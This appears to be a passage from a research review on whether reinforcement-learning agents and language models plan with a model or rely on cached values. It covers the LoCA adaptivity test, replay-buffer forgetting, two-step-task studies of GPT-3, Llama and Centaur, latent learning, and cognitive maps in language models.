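| Planner with a learning rate one-tenth as high | 78,790 | 0 |
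| Cached-value learner | 30,090 | 14,920 |

The slow planner needed far more experience than the cached-value learner to learn from scratch, but it adapted perfectly to the local change. The test therefore distinguishes planning from fast learning.

### MuZero's partial success

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, an agent that had achieved record scores on Atari video games. MuZero learns a model and uses it to search through possible actions before each choice. The researchers gave it a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by almost stopping at the bottom.

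MuZero's best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a cached-value learner and zero for an ideal planner. Its regret under five other settings ranged from 2,460 to 6,120. With its best settings, MuZero learned more slowly from scratch than the cached-value learner but adapted faster after the first two phases, so it had carried over something useful and was not simply behaving like a model-free agent. The experiment used an independently written version of MuZero, which may differ from the original.

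Part of the explanation may be that MuZero, like a person who uses the plan-until-habit strategy, searches a limited distance ahead and then relies on a stored value. If that value still reflects the old reward at T1, a search that starts too far away to reach T1 will not correct it.

Van Seijen and colleagues identified another possible cause by comparing simulated learners whose models predicted one, two or five steps ahead. When learning from scratch, the five-step learner had the lowest regret, at 34,510, and the one-step learner had 42,980. After the local change, the order reversed, with a regret of 34,770 for the five-step learner and 1,680 for the one-step learner. A five-step prediction, like a successor representation, holds only if the agent keeps to its old policy, so it is misleading once a different route becomes best.

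### Planners that fail the test

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, pointed out that regret in the third phase is hard to interpret. By then the agent can explore the whole environment again, so better exploration or a better way of representing states can also lower its regret. They replaced regret with a simpler criterion: an agent passes if its average return (total discounted reward per run) comes close to the best possible in both of the first two phases. Test runs start from all over the environment, even though training in the second phase takes place only near T1. Agents that never master the first phase are not judged.

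They applied this criterion to three planners in a small grid. All three learned a model, updated one stored value at each time step, and looked ahead with the model when choosing an action:

| What the model predicts | Which state's value it updates | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A state picked at random | passes | passes |
| One step ahead | The current state | passes | fails |
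| Two steps ahead | A state picked at random | passes | fails |

The first two planners differ only in which states they update. In the second phase, both learn that T1 now gives a reward of 1. The planner that picks states at random can use its model to revise values everywhere, including in states it has not visited since the change. The other revises values only near T1, because it is always there. Its model contains the information needed to choose correctly elsewhere, but the planner never uses it to update those values. The third planner fails because its two-step predictions assume that it will keep heading for T1.

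The planner that passes the LoCA test looks only one step ahead when it chooses an action. Beyond that step, it relies on stored values that it has updated in the background, as Dyna does. The test's second phase is long enough for these updates, so passing shows that an agent has spread new information through its values or plans, but not that it plans when it chooses an action.

Average return can also be misleading when researchers use it to rank agents that fail. In the second phase, a model-free learner with cached values earned more than the two failing planners, although it had not adapted any better. It kept going to T1, a poor choice that still gave a reward of 1, while the planners moved back and forth without reaching either exit.

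### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions when choosing what to do. DreamerV2 uses simulated experience to train a policy, much as Dyna uses it to update values. Van Seijen and colleagues could not score PlaNet because it never learned the Mountain Car task. Wan and colleagues used an easier task in which the agent moves a jointed arm so that its tip touches one of two targets. One target, surrounded by a one-way boundary, served as T1, and the other served as T2.

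Both agents learned the first phase well but failed the second. Wan and colleagues examined the rewards that the agents' models predicted and traced the failure to the replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which these agents train their models. A large buffer still contained many experiences of T1 from before the change, so the models kept predicting too high a reward there.

Clearing the buffer at the start of the second phase corrected the prediction at T1, but the agents then trained only on experiences from near T1. Their models lost what they had learned about the rest of the environment, including the reward at T2. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new data overwrites what it learned earlier. A small buffer causes the same problem, while a large one retains old experiences that keep the model predicting the wrong reward at T1.

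PlaNet plans, but it failed because its predictions were wrong. Wan and colleagues could see this error by inspecting the agent's model, whereas an experimenter could only suspect a similar error in a rat that had not registered an empty feeder.

Wan and colleagues also showed that an agent with a learned model could pass a Mountain Car version of the test. The agent was a modified version of Dyna, and its model was simpler than a neural network, in that learning about one state changed the predictions for only a few others. The original version had failed because its background updates used artificial states that did not correspond to any real position of the car. The modified version updated states from recent experience instead. When they replaced the simpler model with neural networks, the agent failed again at every buffer size they tried.

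### Forgetting only the outdated memories

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which experiences the agent deletes. When an ordinary buffer is full, it deletes its oldest experience, whereas theirs deletes the oldest one from the same neighborhood as the new experience. When the agent visits T1 after the change, new experiences gradually replace the outdated ones there, while those from T2 remain.

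The agent first has to learn which states are neighbors. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues let it act at random at the start of training, then trained a network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. Two experiences count as neighbors if the codes of their starting states are close enough. The buffer can hold only a fixed number of experiences from each neighborhood, so it ends up with a fairly even sample of the whole environment.

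With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed the test with the jointed arm. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the targets changed position from one run to the next. Its model correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, whereas it had predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. A neural-network version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and in a small grid. On Mountain Car it needed only about 30,000 stored experiences, whereas it had failed even with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million.

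In the small grid, agents with the largest ordinary buffers performed almost optimally for part of the second phase, then got worse. At first, their buffers held enough new experiences of T1 to correct its value and enough old ones to preserve the rest of the model. As the old experiences disappeared, the agents lost the knowledge that depended on them. An experimenter who tested one of these agents only once could have classed it as a planner or not, depending on when the test took place.

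The new buffer did not change how the agents planned, so their earlier failures came from what their models had learned, not from an inability to use a model. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2018 to 2020, so their original scores show how those designs handled outdated experience but are weak evidence about later agents.

The repair has been shown to work only under fairly easy conditions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed rewards but not transitions. If a route closed, some neighboring states would no longer be close, and the agent would have to relearn which memories belong together. Random exploration could reach every important part of their environments, but it would not do so in larger ones. The arm needed only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. Over longer distances, an accurate model may not be enough, because planning errors can build up over more steps.

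## Language models on the two-step task

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Researchers usually give it the two-step task without first training it on that task, whereas agents that play Sokoban or Mountain Car are trained on those tasks first. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn from its choices only through changes in its activity, like the network that Wang and colleagues trained by meta-reinforcement learning. Unlike a rat or a Sokoban agent, it may have been trained on text that describes the experiment.

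### A space trip told in words

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the task into a story about space travel. A program writes a prompt, which is the text the model has to continue, and the prompt lists the earlier trips and asks for the next choice. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, used the same method. Shortened and reworded, one of their prompts looks like this:

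> You are looking for treasure on distant planets, where you can trade with aliens. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes over time.
>
> Two days ago you took the ship to planet Y, landed on planet Y, dealt with alien J and got junk.
>
> Yesterday you took the ship to planet Y, landed on planet X, dealt with alien D and got treasure.
>
> Will you take the ship to planet X or to planet Y today?

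After the model chooses a ship, the program randomly selects where it lands, with a 70% chance of the planet the ship is named after. The program then prompts the model to choose one of two aliens to trade with, adds the result to the list of trips and starts the next day. In the example, yesterday's ship to planet Y landed on planet X, a rare transition, and the trip yielded treasure. A planner should therefore take the ship to planet X today, while a learner that reinforces its first choice should take the ship to planet Y again.

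### Model-based scores in GPT-3 and GPT-4

Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, in 200 games of 20 trips each. After finding treasure, GPT-3 repeated its choice of ship less often if the transition had been rare than if it had been common. After finding junk, it repeated its choice more often if the transition had been rare, but this effect was much weaker. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach.

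They were surprised by this because GPT-3 had given the quick but wrong answer to all three trick questions in a test that rewards careful thought. It also ignored causal information in a later experiment on causal reasoning. They warned that a different prompt might change the two-step result, and that standard psychological tasks may be easy enough to make a model look more intelligent than it is.

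Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the task to 35 models, with a default of 100 games of 20 trips. Their measure of "model-basedness" is the size of the interaction between reward and transition in a regression on stay probabilities. They scaled it so that a model choosing at random scores zero and the average person scores one. The commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Larger models tended to score higher, but neither the amount of training text nor training on computer code made a clear difference. The effect of size is less certain because the sizes of some commercial models were guesses.

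A score above the human average doesn't mean that GPT-4 planned better than people, because Coda-Forno and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, whereas people choose somewhat randomly. The planner in the earlier worked example scored about 48 percentage points with β at 5. If it always took the better option, it would score 200 with the same calculations.

Finding more treasure does not show that a model planned, either. Coda-Forno and colleagues observed that models that did well on the task also had high model-basedness, but they note that model-based and model-free strategies earn about the same in this version. The better models may instead have followed the story and used the outcomes more consistently.

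### Ship names that give away the answer

In the original task, people had to learn which symbol usually led to which screen, but in the text version each ship's name states its usual destination. A model can therefore produce the model-based pattern with a simple rule, naming the same planet again after finding treasure there and the other planet after finding junk. Akam and colleagues described this shortcut, in which the last outcome serves as a cue for the next choice. An animal would need long practice to learn it, but a language model might need none, because the same words, "planet X", appear in both the outcome and the question. A model that follows the rule would make the same choices whether it was predicting where the ship will land or only matching words.

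Giving the ships neutral names would make word matching useless, and reversing the transitions partway through a game would defeat any fixed rule.

The games are also very short. In 20 trips, a model encounters about six rare transitions, perhaps three of which end in treasure. Pooling 200 games gives a precise average, but it can't show what a model would do after long experience. Such short games also make it hard to check whether trips from several days ago still affect the choice, as they would for a planner.

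The 200 games are not equivalent to 200 participants, because every game used the same weights and the same story, and GPT-3 always gave its most probable answer. The games therefore differed mainly in their random outcomes. The small error bars show that GPT-3 behaved consistently when given this prompt, but a new story could still produce a different result.

### Prediction errors inside Llama

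Different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so some researchers have looked at a model's internal activity. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B. In their version of the two-step task, a first choice of left or right led to an apple or an orange, and a second choice of left or right earned points. The result of every action was deterministic, and in the main experiment the points never changed.

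Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each game. It earned more than it would have by chance and often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion weights did not. Demircan and colleagues fitted three simple learners to Llama's choices. A cached-value learner that took later rewards into account fitted best, with an error score of 2,729. A learner that counted only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and one that repeated its most frequent choices scored 5,745.

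They also looked for the prediction errors that such a cached-value learner would use. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe another network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the learner's prediction error. When the researchers set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and behaved less like the cached-value learner. Removing an unrelated feature from the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's.

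This is good evidence that a signal resembling a prediction error helps Llama learn from the text in its prompt. It need not conflict with the model-based reading of GPT-3's choices, because Demircan and colleagues did not include a planner among the learners they compared, and their game had no rare transitions. When transitions are certain and rewards are fixed, a planner and a cached-value learner end up making the same choices, as in the two-feeder maze before anyone empties a feeder.

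In other games, a reward or a transition changed halfway through. The researchers used these games to train the autoencoders on a wider range of activity, but not to test Llama's first choice after it had learned of a change beyond the starting state. That test would have helped separate planning from cached values.

Prediction errors can be about future states rather than rewards, as they are when a successor representation is learned. When Demircan and colleagues had Llama predict sequences of words without any rewards, its features correlated more strongly with a successor representation (0.62) than with a table of one-step transitions (0.49). Finding prediction errors inside a model therefore doesn't show that it relies on cached rewards.

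### Predicting people with Centaur

Language models can also predict what people will choose in the two-step task. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B with a small number of added weights, which were trained on written records of people's sessions in 160 experiments. It therefore learned to match human choices, including poor ones.

Researchers score such predictions with a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Random guessing between two options has an average penalty of 0.693. On the magic carpet version of the task, Centaur's average penalty was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60% for the person's choice.

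Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that such success does not show that Centaur works like a human mind. They call the mistake the "ascription fallacy", which means explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains human output because the two outputs are the same. A model trained to match human choices should match them whatever its mechanism.

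Centaur's simulated choices support this argument. When Centaur generates whole games by itself, its model-basedness varies across games much as it does across people, from mostly model-free to mostly model-based. A single set of weights thus produces both behavioral signatures. The pattern in a given game shows what kind of participant Centaur is imitating, but not how it computes that participant's choices.

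Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether ordinary language models could predict people as well as Centaur does. They gave five models a file of information about the task's rewards and had them predict 300 human choices. The table compares the results with published scores for Centaur, the usual hybrid of planning and cached values, and Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training:

| Predictor | Average penalty | Typical probability of the person's choice |
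|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with the file | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Hybrid model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |

The five models came close to Centaur, but Da Pelo and colleagues advise against treating the scores as strictly comparable. They estimated the five models' probabilities from 150 repeated answers to each question, whereas Centaur's came directly from its calculations.

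A bigger problem is that the file included reward information about the trial the models were predicting, which a person would not have had when choosing. When the researchers removed it, the penalty rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the penalty for random guessing. Much of the models' apparent success may therefore have come from this information.

The hybrid model was also at a disadvantage because it had been fitted to people who played the spaceship version, not the magic carpet one. A simplified hybrid fitted to other people who had played the magic carpet version had a penalty of 0.59, which narrows Centaur's lead. The penalties also average over both choices in each trial, and the second choice requires no planning. A model could improve its score by predicting that choice better, even if it captured nothing about how people choose the first symbol.

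Da Pelo and colleagues also argue from Centaur's design that it lacks the mechanisms people use. They say that it doesn't learn step by step, since its weights don't change during a game, and that it has no explicit calculation that combines transitions with values. Neither argument is decisive, because the network that Wang and colleagues trained learned with fixed weights, and Bush and colleagues found plans in a Sokoban network that had no built-in model. Finding out whether Centaur does anything similar would require examining its internal activity.

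In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a model that predicts behavior in many settings, as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. They say researchers should next translate Centaur into such a theory.

They demonstrated one way to do this with a task in which people chose between products using expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple rule did not, then revised the rule until it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Researchers can read and test the revised rule as an explanation, while Centaur was used to find where the earlier rule was wrong. *Centaur: A model without a theory* disputes the claim that Centaur itself contributes to a theory, but praises the collection of experiments behind it.

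Predicting two-step choices also doesn't seem to require a very large model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies similar training to smaller models. It lists penalties of 0.48 to 0.52 for the 2016 data from Kool and colleagues, and 0.53 to 0.55 for their 2017 data.

### Using a language model to improve the hybrid

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model's internal activity to look for strategies that the hybrid model leaves out. They grouped features that respond to similar texts and described each group's apparent function. They then selected people whose two-step choices a language model predicted better than the hybrid model did, and examined which feature groups were linked to that advantage.

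From these descriptions and the behavioral data, an AI system wrote new versions of the hybrid. The additions included a changing balance between planning and cached values, an influence from earlier trials, and switching according to rules. As a comparison, the same system also wrote versions from the behavioral data alone. The researchers tested the results on other people, using a score that penalizes extra parameters, so lower is better:

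| Model | First dataset (206 people) | Second dataset (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Original hybrid | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Revised from behavior alone | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Revised from behavior and internal activity | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The internal activity helped in both datasets and accounted for almost all of the improvement in the first. The results suggest that the hybrid misses something predictable about people. They don't show that the language model plans, because it was predicting people's choices rather than making its own. Also, a useful description of a feature may not describe exactly what the feature does.

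Sun and colleagues also used the groups of features to predict brain activity in ten people doing the task. The average correlation was 0.355, compared with 0.344 for the best alternative. This small difference shows that the features carry information related to brain activity during the task, but it provides little evidence about how either the people or the model chose.

### Written reasoning and newer models

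Many language models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two prompts that encourage this on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Telling the models to break the problem into smaller steps raised their model-basedness by 65% on average, and telling them to identify the relevant principles first raised it by 119%. The researchers call this an initial observation, but it shows that a model's score depends partly on the prompt.

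The written steps become part of the model's input before it chooses. A model could therefore work out a ship's likely destination in writing even if it would not have done so when answering immediately. The instruction to look for principles might also lead it to draw on descriptions of the two-step task in its training data.

Experimenters could test whether a model uses its written steps by editing them. If they changed a sentence about where a ship usually lands and the model then chose a different ship, the sentence must have affected its choice. Preventing the model from writing steps would resemble giving people a distracting task, though the model might still plan without them.

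The stay-probability results from GPT-3 and *CogBench* come from models released by 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Evidence about newer reasoning models is less direct. Da Pelo and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had them predict people's choices instead of doing the task themselves. DeepSeek-R1 made the worst predictions of the five models, but this does not mean that it would plan badly, because people often don't plan in this task.

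In a related test from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models gathered evidence over 2 to 15 rounds and then had to identify the biased button, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. All eight model configurations that used extended reasoning became more accurate with more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. Only one configuration without written reasoning clearly improved. Reasoning models might therefore learn from two-step outcomes better than GPT-3 did, but the result doesn't show that they would plan, because finding a biased button does not require predicting which state an action leads to.

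### Forecasting the result from published text

A language model may also have read what a planner is supposed to do. Researchers have written about the two-step task since 2011, and their articles explain which choices count as model-based, such as switching after a rare transition and a reward. Generating new games with a program prevents a model from memorizing the right sequence of answers, but the model may still have read this rule.

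Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 solved a famous logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, but gave a wrong answer when they listed the same cards in a different order. They moved on to generated tasks such as the two-step task partly because familiar material can be misleading in this way.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a way to check whether a model could have produced a result by extrapolating from its training text. They developed it for studies that describe language models in psychiatric terms, such as "anxious". The main steps are:

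1. Decide what to measure and how close a forecast must be to count as correct.
2. Choose at least two forecasting models from other developers, if possible including one trained before the study appeared.
3. Show them the text that the tested model will read, and have them predict the result for a person and for a language model, using several wordings.
4. Run the experiment repeatedly, and compare the forecasts with the results and with the variation between runs.

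Using other developers' models matters because a copy of the tested model might give the same answer for reasons unrelated to published text. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same public literature but otherwise have little in common.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the check on an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read stories about traumatic events and fell after it then read relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers answered that they didn't know the study, but they correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both changes. They did not predict the score in each condition. When one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the questionnaire itself, its score fell by more than any of the forecasts.

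If the forecast is correct, the experiment can't distinguish a human-like process from a continuation of familiar text, because both would produce the same answers. The model may still have the human-like process. If the forecast is wrong and the result repeats across runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model. A wrong forecast alone isn't evidence of a human-like process, since the result could have other explanations, such as how the model handles the answer format.

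Researchers could apply the check to the two-step task, because the rules and the record of trips are text that a forecasting model can read. But a correct forecast would be harder to interpret than in the anxiety experiment. The best choice of ship follows from the transitions and rewards, so a forecasting model could work it out by planning, even if it had never read about the task before. If researchers dismissed every result that other models could forecast, they would also dismiss results that came from successful planning.

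## Latent learning, maps and devaluation in language models

The text version of the two-step task puts everything a language model needs into the prompt. Latent learning instead requires a model to use what it learned during training for a purpose that never came up there. Tolman's rats did this when they used what they had learned in an unrewarded maze to get to food. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks often can't do this with knowledge stored in their weights, but can when the same information is in their prompt.

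### Reversed facts and unused codes

A language model that learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but usually not "Who taught Aristotle?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can answer both questions. It has therefore stored the fact and can reverse it when it is in the prompt, but usually can't reverse it from memory.

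Lampinen and colleagues studied the problem in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained the networks from scratch on invented material, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In one experiment, the material described 1,000 imaginary things and 20 relations between them, each with a reverse, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The networks trained on 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 in reverse, which left 200 reversals for testing. Some documents stated a fact in both directions, so the training included examples of reversing a fact from the same document. The networks learned the forward versions of the 200 test facts but got almost none of the reversals right.

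Another experiment used 4,096 codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. The networks trained on a list of each code's substitutions and on messages encoded with it. In some codes, certain symbols appeared in the list but never in the training messages. After training, the networks could recite the whole list. They could also encode messages made of the unused symbols if the list was in the prompt, but without it they scored close to zero.

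In both experiments, the networks had the information and the skill to use it but could not combine them. Planning could fail for the same reason if a network's weights stored which state follows which, but the network could not use that information to choose an action.

Association can sometimes hide the problem. If a network has read many facts about birds with wings, it may correctly guess that eagles have wings without having combined "eagles are birds" with "birds have wings". In a third experiment, with more natural sentences, networks did fairly well on reversals when these associative cues were strong and worse when Lampinen and colleagues weakened them. Association might also explain some earlier successes. In one example, researchers trained a model on separate documents saying that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The model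 would then answer in German when told to respond as Latent's AI. Lampinen and colleagues add that success rates in such studies are usually low.

### Objects passed on the way to other goals

Lampinen and colleagues also built a maze test modeled on the rat experiments. Each maze had 20 objects in its rooms, and a cue indicated which one the agent had to reach. During training, 15 of the objects were goals. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them, much as Spence and Lippitt's sated rats walked past food and water. These five objects differed from maze to maze, so an agent could learn what their cues meant in other mazes.

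Lampinen and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning from images, in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms. They also trained it to reconstruct what it saw, so it could not ignore the objects it passed. A second agent learned to copy the best routes from text records, in 100 mazes of 25 rooms. Both agents could reach the 15 practiced objects from new starting places, but they did much worse with the five they had not practiced reaching. Some of their successes with those five may have come from wandering until the object came into view.

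A planner that knew the layout and the position of every object would do about equally well on all 20 goals. An agent that had learned a separate response for each combination of place and goal would fail on the five it hadn't practiced. The results are closer to the second pattern, but they don't show why. The agents might have learned the layout but not the objects' positions, or stored both in a form they could use only for practiced goals.

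### Bringing an old experience back

Since the networks did well with information in the prompt, Lampinen and colleagues gave them several earlier documents or maze runs, at least one of them relevant, before they answered or acted. This retrieval let networks solve most of the held-out reversals and codes. It also helped both maze agents reach the five unpracticed objects, though they still did far worse than with practiced ones. Following a long route from a retrieved run may be harder than reading off a single fact.

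Neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training on more documents at once helped. The networks also needed practice using information in their context. When no training documents stated a fact in both directions, a network with retrieval got only about 12% of the reversals right. Without comparable practice on the codes, it scored about 6%.

These experiments show what a network can do once it has the right memory, but the experimenters selected that memory. For the agent that learned from text records, they chose earlier runs that started at or near the agent's position and passed the goal object. The agent could follow such a run until it saw the object, without needing a map of the maze.

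Another solution is to generate reversed facts or rehearse routes to other objects during training. Like replay in a Dyna agent, this makes the later choice easy, but it requires guessing in advance which questions or goals will matter. Lampinen and colleagues expect that animals use both methods. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering particular events, prevents latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

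### Training without rewards

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* that language models do show latent learning, but they use the term differently. They mean that a period of training without rewards improves a model and makes later training with rewards more effective.

Their method starts from a common way of training models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes four answers to each question, and correct answers earn a reward. Each answer then gets a weight, called its advantage:

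advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues gave every answer, right or wrong, an advantage of 1. In both phases, a penalty kept the model close to its starting version.

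They tested six models on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Model (billions of weights) | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1) | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama (3) | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama (8) | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen (1.5) | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
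| Qwen (3) | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen (7) | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards, some by a lot. The advantage of two-phase training over rewards alone was much smaller, at 0.4 to 3.1 points. Xiong and colleagues report the best average each model reached, which is partly luck. Two of the six problem sets are also small, with 30 and 40 questions. Five more correct answers on those sets account for 2.5 of the 3.1 points gained by the smallest Qwen model.

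Results varied more on tasks that involve operating phones and computers from screenshots. In one test, a model with three billion weights improved without rewards from choosing the right type of action 38.3% of the time to 67.3%. A model with seven billion weights improved from 55.7% to 57.7% on that test and got slightly worse on several others.

Since the unrewarded phase treats right and wrong answers alike, any improvement must build on what a model already tends to do. The largest Llama model rose from 23.0% to 64.4% on a set of school word problems without feedback on whether its answers were correct. It could probably already solve many of these problems, and the training changed how it presented its answers. The training formula may also favor short answers, because it averages over the words of each answer and so gives each word in a short answer more weight. This would help a model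 that tends to ramble or run out of space.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the unrewarded phase can't make a model worse than its starting version. One assumption is that the current model has already shifted towards better answers relative to the starting version. At the first update the two versions are identical and the formula in the proof returns the same model unchanged, so the proof doesn't explain how the improvement begins.

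The phases follow the same order as in Tolman's experiment but differ in content. A rat in an unrewarded maze sees where each turn leads. In the mathematics training, the model receives a question and its own answers, with no indication of whether they are correct, so it has no new environment to learn about. Strengthening an answer just because the model produced it is closer to Watson's principle of frequency, or to the view that habits grow through repetition.

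The improvement also wasn't latent, because most of these models improved clearly before the first reward. Blodgett's unfed rats improved little until they found food.

If each phase lasted the 500 steps that Xiong and colleagues list in their settings, the two-phase models in the final comparison had as much rewarded training as the others but twice as much overall. Giving another group of models an unrewarded phase on unrelated questions would show whether the benefit came from the material or from extra practice at writing answers. As it stands, the experiment shows that training on unchecked answers can help a model, which is compatible with the failures that Lampinen and colleagues found.

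### Routes and detours described in text

A language model could also build a map from information in its prompt, but models did badly at this in 2023. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested eight of them, including GPT-4, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models had to find routes, shortcuts and detours, and even the best ones made up connections and got caught in loops.

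Some later models do better, but their success depends on the maze's format and on whether they reason in writing. In *SpatialBench*, a set of maze tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning solved 86% of five-by-five mazes given as a sequence of symbols and 34% of those drawn as a grid. A planner with an accurate map would do equally well in either format, so part of the difficulty probably lies in building the map. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved no mazes without written reasoning and 78% with it. Both are small, fast models from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

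### Maps from wandering and from seeking goals

Whether a language model forms a map may depend on its training task. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on four-by-four grids. The squares had random two-letter names that changed from grid to grid, so the models could not memorize them. One model learned to predict each next move in random walks of 120 steps. Another was given a walk that visited every square once and learned to write the shortest path between two squares.

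The random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on larger, five-by-five grids and could complete a tour of every square by returning to the start. The shortest-path model was perfect at the task it was trained on, but found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the other. It found none when the input walk had a different length.

Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the models' internal activity for all the earlier direction words, such as "north". When they did this in the early layers, the random-walk model could not complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Erasure from the eighth of its 12 layers onwards made no difference. By then, the model had apparently converted the list of moves into a position on the grid, and a simple probe could read the coordinates from its activity. The shortest-path model depended on the direction words to some extent in every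 layer. Further training with random walks improved its score on five-by-five grids to 42.2%, but it still depended on the direction words.

The model with the clearest map was never trained to reach a goal, and the model that found the shortest routes seemed to have no such map. Finding good routes in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence of a map. Having a map is also weak evidence of planning, because a model can complete a loop without comparing routes to a goal. The experiment used one type of small network and tiny grids, so larger language models may behave differently.

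### Combining links when a question arrives

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied when larger models combine what they read. They gave 11 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, two statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked how Alice and Carol were related. Other questions concerned ages, biological interactions and similar relations. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

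A model could get the answer in two ways. It could work out Carol's place in the family as it reads, much as an animal can keep a running total of its turns and distances. Or it could store two separate links and combine them when asked, as a planner chains one-step transitions.

To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues recorded a model's activity as it read a second text, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then replaced the activity for "Beth has daughter Carol" in the first text with the activity for the same words in the second. If this activity included Carol's place in the whole family, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister. If it held only the link between Beth and Carol, the model should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

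The models mostly gave the second answer, so they seem to store links separately and combine them on demand. There were exceptions, especially with family trees, where some answers moved towards the relationship in the other text. Qin and colleagues could not explain why this happened for only some questions.

They also altered a few stored entries so that a model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but gave someone else as Beth's mother. So the two directions of the fact depended on different entries, even though the model could normally use the fact in both directions.

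This is better evidence about mechanism than correct answers alone, because the accounts predicted different results from the same change. It shows that large models can combine links as planning requires. But the chains had only two links, and the models answered questions instead of choosing actions based on their expected outcomes.

### A devaluation experiment for language models

Schulz and Scheuber, who proposed the check based on other models' forecasts, also describe how to run a devaluation experiment on a language model. No published study appears to have done so as of early December 2026. The design has four steps:

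1. Reward an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make the outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so they can't learn during the test.
4. Give an untrained copy of the same model a written history of the training, and test it in the same way.

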